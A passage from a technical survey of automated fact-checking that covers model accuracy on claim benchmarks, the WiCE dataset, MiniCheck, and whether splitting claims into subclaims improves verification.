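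Memory is harder to control, since *AVeriTeC* came out in 2023 and newer models may have read about its claims in training. In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chen, He and Li (2026) reduced this risk by using 199 claims from fact-checks published after GPT-4o's training data ended, and by limiting the search to pages that predate each claim. GPT-4o got 54.5 percent right, and 60.1 percent when it could consult procedures based on the guidelines of the news agency Agence France-Presse. Qwen3.5, a newer model, did best with 62.9 percent, but it may have seen some of the claims before.

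GPT-4o's 60.1 percent is probably the fairest of these estimates, but GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones would likely do better. The same paper collects earlier results on *AVeriTeC*, where agents reached 54.2 to 72.8 percent with evidence they found themselves and over 81.6 percent with evidence people chose. Finding evidence was still a major weakness, as it had been in 2023.

For someone who just wants to know if a claim is true, finding a published fact-check is the best thing a chatbot can do. In a comparison on ten claims in *Althea* (2026), ChatGPT and the researchers' own tool, Althea, got all ten right, Google's AI Mode got nine and Perplexity got eight. For a claim about a house that the Obamas had rented, Althea simply displayed the "false" rating from the fact-checking site Snopes.

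### When models and experts disagree

Several recent results suggest that models reject too many true claims. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026), GPT-5.4 had to separate PolitiFact's false and mostly false claims from its true and mostly true ones. This task is easier than choosing among six labels, and it leaves out "half true" claims. The model correctly identified 91 percent of the false and mostly false claims but only 66 percent of the true and mostly true ones.

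Some of these rejections may be justified. *NewsBench* (2026) compared an AI judge with experts on claims in AI-written news and found the same tendency. Fact-checkers then reviewed more than 200 claims that the AI had called false and the experts had called true. In 60 percent of them, the AI was right or the claim was ambiguous. For example, one sentence said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. Counting every disagreement with an expert as the AI's mistake therefore understates how well it does.

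A correct verdict doesn't guarantee a useful fact-check either. A 2026 study by Jia and colleagues, which UT Austin's *Protecting Information Integrity* lists among its publications, is titled *Beyond Accuracy: Experts See AI Fact-Checks as Accurate but Less Useful*. Users of X seem to view AI fact-checks more favorably. Volunteers on the platform write and rate "Community Notes" that add context to misleading posts. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) found that notes written by a language model got higher helpfulness scores than human ones, once the researchers adjusted for differences in exposure.

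## Deciding whether a document supports a claim

After a system finds a relevant page, it still has to judge whether the page establishes the claim. Durrett's group studied this step mainly on Wikipedia, where footnotes already pair sentences with their sources, which removes web search as a source of error. In *WiCE*, Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) turned almost 2,000 of these pairs into a dataset.

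The claim-document pairs in WiCE are harder than those in FEVER, which uses invented claims. The team examined 50 claims from each dataset and found that 68 percent of WiCE's required an inference about the situation, compared with 24 percent of FEVER's. Others required background knowledge. For example, one Wikipedia sentence says United beat Arsenal 5–4, but the cited page calls the winners the "Busby Babes", so the reader has to know that this was a nickname for Manchester United.

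### From a footnote to a label

The team took sentences from the August 2019 version of Wikipedia and used Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, to find the pages they cite. They then split each sentence into subclaims, short statements that each give one piece of its information. Their method, Claim-Split, prompts GPT-3.5 with six worked examples and the instruction "Segment the following sentence into individual facts." The average sentence produced three subclaims.

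Online workers checked the splits for 700 sentences. The subclaims covered everything in the sentence 92.3 percent of the time, and 97.7 percent of the subclaims were correct. The team fixed the errors by hand and used these sentences as development and test data.

Workers also compared every subclaim with the cited page, chose one of three labels, marked the sentences that support it and highlighted any words without support. The label for the whole sentence follows from a rule. It is "supported" if all the subclaims are, "not supported" if none of them are even partly, and "partially supported" otherwise. These are the shares in the development data:

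| Label | Whole sentences | Subclaims |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 33.0% | 55.8% |
| Partially supported | 54.7% | 18.2% |
| Not supported | 12.3% | 25.9% |

Sources fully support only a third of the sentences in the dataset, but that share doesn't apply to Wikipedia's cited sentences in general, because the team kept just 16.3 percent of the sentences they started with. Many dropped out for technical reasons, such as a missing page, but the last filter removed easy cases on purpose. The team ran a fairly weak entailment model on the remaining sentences and discarded the 45 percent for which it classified every subclaim as supported. If the model was right about all of those, about 63 percent of the sentences before that filter had full support. A sentence without support can also be true, since the cited page may omit the fact.

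In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini check nearly 100,000 subclaims from Wikipedia biographies against the cited sources that are freely available online. In their development data, 26.5 percent of subclaims had no support. WiCE's figure is almost the same, at 25.9 percent, but this is probably a coincidence, because Walden and colleagues covered only biographies and, unlike WiCE, did not remove the easy cases.

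### Reading a page in pieces

The cited pages average about 120 sentences, which was too long for the entailment models of the time. Kamoi and colleagues therefore cut each page into chunks of up to 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The model estimates the probability that each chunk supports the claim, and the page gets the highest of these scores:

score(claim, page) = max over chunks of P(supported | claim, chunk)

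The same model did much better with chunks (an F1 of 64.3) than with single sentences (48.0), probably because a sentence that begins with "he" or "it" means little by itself. But taking the maximum can't combine evidence from different chunks. If the first chunk gives a person's job and the last gives the year they started, neither alone supports a sentence that mentions both.

For these tests the team merged "partially supported" and "not supported" into one label. F1 measures performance on the "supported" label, so a system that labels every claim "supported" would score about 50.

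| Whole sentences | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| T5-3B trained on other entailment data | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| T5-3B also trained on WiCE | 72.1 | 79.1 |
| The same model, given the right sentences | 78.0 | 84.4 |
| People | 83.3 | 92.0 |

The third row is an oracle setting, and its six-point gain suggests that many errors came from failing to find the evidence within the page. The best model for picking out the supporting sentences had an F1 of 67.4, compared with 90.9 for people. The human scores are imprecise, though, because they come from only 50 sentences. People made four labelling mistakes on these, and one fewer would have raised the human score of 83.3 by about four points.

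Later models still had difficulty picking out the right sentences. In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification*, Alt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had models rank evidence for 1,000 claims, 200 of them from WiCE, so that a reader could stop reading as early as possible. The best score was 0.75, where 1 means that the reader sees nothing unnecessary and 0.5 corresponds to one unnecessary sentence.

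### How newer models do

In 2023, Kamoi and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the right sentences for 100 claims. On whole claims, its F1 was 61.0, compared with 77.8 for T5-3B, a much smaller model trained on WiCE. On subclaims, GPT-4 scored slightly higher than T5-3B, 91.1 to 88.7. These results are now mostly of historical interest because they come from the June 2023 version of GPT-4 with a short prompt.

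More recent scores come from LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that Tang and colleagues released with MiniCheck. It now combines 11 datasets, including WiCE. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* defines the task as checking whether the context logically supports a statement, which is different from asking whether the statement is true. The score is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims rejected)

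Guessing scores 50 on WiCE. Tang and colleagues reported 80.4 for GPT-4 in 2024. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that by November 2026, the six systems with the highest overall averages scored between 82.7 and 87.1 on WiCE. Most of these systems are "decision models", which answer a fixed question with a probability instead of writing text.

The 87.1 is a balanced accuracy and the human score of 83.3 is an F1, so the comparison does not show that these systems have passed human performance. The published figures allow a rough conversion. One commercial model that Hobbs and Hinson tested accepted 88.3 percent of WiCE's 111 supported test claims and rejected 83.4 percent of the other 247. That gives a balanced accuracy of 85.8 and an F1 of about 78, which is roughly T5-3B's F1 in 2023 when it was given the right sentences. Converting the human score to balanced accuracy gives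 a figure between 86 and 95, depending on whether the four human mistakes were wrong acceptances or wrong rejections. The best systems are therefore probably close to human level on this test, or slightly below it.

The remaining errors may have as much to do with standards as with reading ability. A general-purpose frontier model, which Hobbs and Hinson do not name, scored 80.7 on a sample of 272 WiCE claims, about the same as GPT-4 two years earlier. Frontier models have very likely become better readers since 2024, so this one was probably stricter than WiCE's workers, especially since it rejected more claims across the whole benchmark than the other two models in the study. The workers agreed only moderately on the labels (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement). If a page confirms everything in a sentence except a trivial detail, careful people can disagree about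 whether it supports the sentence.

### Putting the parts back together

If a system scores each subclaim separately, it needs a way to turn the scores into one judgment. The yes-share rule for political claims took a plain average, which lets two true parts outvote a false one. Kamoi and colleagues used the harmonic mean:

H = n / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/sₙ)

Here n is the number of subclaims and each s is a subclaim's score. Suppose a sentence has three subclaims, with scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10. The sum of the reciprocals is 1.05 + 1.11 + 10 = 12.16, so H = 3/12.16, or about 0.25. The ordinary average is 0.65, so a cut-off of 0.5 on the average would classify the sentence as supported even though one of its subclaims has almost no support.

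The strictest option is to take the lowest score, here 0.10. The team found this too sensitive to mistakes, because one bad split or one misread subclaim is enough to give a supported sentence a low score. The harmonic mean is a compromise, and it gets more lenient as sentences get longer. With five subclaims at 0.95 and one at 0.10, it rises to 0.39.

### Does splitting improve the verdict?

Kamoi and colleagues compared judging whole claims with judging subclaims and combining the scores. They tested several versions of T5 on four datasets and measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen supported claim scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. Splitting claims raised AUROC in nine of the ten comparisons in their main results, and five of the gains were statistically significant.

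Splitting sentences into subclaims mostly helped weaker systems. For T5-3B trained only on WiCE, AUROC rose from 82.0 to 88.0 and F1 from 65.3 to 72.7. For the best model, which had more training data, AUROC rose by only 1.5 points and F1 fell from 72.1 to 71.4. Splitting may have helped partly because the page was scored in chunks. The maximum rule prevents a whole sentence from drawing on more than one chunk, but after splitting, each subclaim can draw on a different one. A model that reads the whole page at once doesn't have this limit, so it has less to gain.

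The group's later work on MiniCheck, its small model for checking AI-written text, is evidence against splitting claims. Tang and colleagues give the example of a generated sentence saying that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control but that experts disagree. In the source, an expert agrees with the airlines about weather and disagrees only about labour. A checker that relies on the overall meaning of the text will miss the error.

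To train a model to catch such errors, the team had GPT-4 write two sentences for each fact in a claim that establish the fact only when combined. GPT-4 then wrote a document containing all of these sentences. Leaving one sentence out produced a nearly identical document that no longer supported the claim. A second method removed sentences from real documents. The best version of MiniCheck was trained on 14,000 of these examples and 21,000 from an older dataset. It averaged 74.7 on the ten datasets then in LLM-AggreFact, close to GPT-4's 75.3, and running the tests cost $0.24, compared with $107 for GPT-4.

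Tang and colleagues repeated the tests with claims split by the WiCE prompt. GPT-4 gained 0.3 points, the best MiniCheck lost 1.4, and six other checkers ranged from a loss of 3.3 to a gain of 1.2. Claims typically had two to four parts, so splitting made checking about two to four times as expensive. The team concluded that splitting isn't worth the added cost until it clearly improves accuracy. They said it may still be necessary for finding evidence, and searching with separate questions did help the group's system for checking political claims.

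The two papers combined the parts differently. Tang and colleagues accepted a claim only if every part passed, which penalises small errors heavily. If a checker accepts 95 percent of supported parts and its mistakes are independent, it will accept only 86 percent of fully supported sentences with three parts. MiniCheck is also trained to check every fact in a sentence without an explicit split, so it is unsurprising that splitting added nothing.

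The system that Hobbs and Hinson built, which their company sells, has the same drawback. It uses several models to check claims part by part. On WiCE, it accepted only 71 percent of supported claims, while the best of its models accepted 88 percent when reading whole claims. On news summaries several sentences long, however, the system beat that model by 9.3 points in balanced accuracy, often because checking one sentence at a time exposed a single wrong detail. Splitting a summary into sentences therefore looks more useful than splitting a sentence into facts, although the system also differs from a single model in other ways.

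In *Decomposition Dilemmas* (2024), Qisheng Hu and colleagues from outside the group looked for the source of the conflicting results. They describe a trade-off in which smaller claims are easier to check but splitting adds errors, so whether splitting helps depends on which effect is larger. Some researchers also use splitting to grade a language model's writing by the share of its subclaims that a source supports. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024), Miriam Wanner and colleagues showed that the same text can get a better or worse grade depending on how it is split.

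### When each part has its own evidence

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, propose that splitting a claim helps only when each subclaim comes with its own evidence. They split 399 complex rumours that spread on Twitter during breaking news into 1,169 subclaims. Annotators used news articles from around the time of the event to label each subclaim true, false or unverified, and marked the passages that justify the label. Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized language model, then judged the rumours that were either true or false.

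| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole claim and all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Subclaims with correct labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Subclaims with correct labels, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Subclaims without labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.581 |
| Subclaims without labels, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |

The gain to 0.627 is statistically significant, unlike the gain to 0.587. The team also tested splitting on two other fact-checking datasets, for which it had only repeated evidence and no labels. Splitting made no significant difference on one and lowered macro-F1 from 0.755 to 0.688 on the other.

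These results support a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. Separate evidence helped only when the researchers also told the model which subclaims were true, which a real system would have to work out itself. Without these labels, separate evidence gave the lowest score in the table. When Qwen predicted the labels itself, it scored 0.596 with separate evidence, but this was on a smaller test set and people had still chosen the passages. Even with the correct label for every subclaim, the model reached only 0.627, so combining the subclaims seems to be a hard problem in its own right, at least for rumours.

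The number of subclaims matters too. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) trained a model to split text in whatever way helps a later version of MiniCheck reach the right verdict. The model averaged about eight subclaims per text and achieved a macro-F1 of 71.8. An older prompt that produced 23 subclaims scored 65.5, and a method that produced fewer than two scored about 66, though with different models. The comparison included only methods that split the text, so it doesn't show whether splitting works better than leaving the text whole.

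### What a sentence loses when it is split

Splitting a claim can introduce errors, as an example from WiCE shows. One claim there is that Elisabeth Murdoch set up the production company Shine Limited after she quit as a broadcaster. Claim-Split divided this into one subclaim about setting up the company and another about quitting, but dropped the word "after". A page could support both subclaims even if the events happened in the opposite order.

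A split can also make a true statement false. Kamoi and colleagues warned their workers about this using a sentence about the Seattle politician Teresa Mosqueda, who was the only member of a state health board to vote against a pay rise for its chief executive. Their example of a bad split is the claim that she was the only member of the board. Magomere and colleagues try to prevent such errors by having their model list the relations in a sentence, such as cause, time and comparison, before splitting it.

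Other subclaims no longer make clear who or what they refer to. Nobody can check "She voted against the increase" without knowing who she is and which increase it was. The usual remedy is decontextualization, rewriting a statement so that it makes sense alone. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 do this for seven of their datasets, and it changed between 11 and 57 percent of the claims in each. None of the eight checkers improved, and some did slightly worse. The documents in these tests were already about the right person or event, so the checkers could usually infer from them what a pronoun meant. A search engine given only "she voted against the increase" lacks that context, and Tang and colleagues still expect decontextualization to matter for search.

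Adding context to a claim also adds details that the evidence must support. In their instructions for checking biographies, Walden and colleagues use the example of a claim that Vidya, the English chef, has poor vision. The claim counts as fully supported only if there is evidence that she is English, that she is a chef, and that she has poor vision. A page about her eyesight that never mentions her job would therefore not fully support the claim, even if "the English chef" was there only to identify her.

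Anisha Gunjal and Durrett address this problem in *Molecular Facts* (2024). They argue that the smallest possible facts are the wrong unit for checking and propose slightly larger ones, which they call molecular. A molecular fact must be clear without the surrounding text (decontextuality) and add as little as possible to achieve that (minimality). For Vidya, adding "the chef" might be enough if no other Vidya is a chef, and adding her nationality would then create one more thing to verify for no benefit.

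Gunjal and Durrett also gave a simple method for generating such facts with a language model. Compared with other ways of adding context, it struck a good balance between short additions and accurate verdicts on ambiguous statements. The right amount of context still depends on what else a reader or search engine might confuse the subject with, which can't be determined from the sentence alone. Kamoi and colleagues discuss a WiCE sentence about a fresco, where a subclaim would need quite a lot of added information to identify the fresco. They point out that this removes some of the benefit of splitting the sentence.
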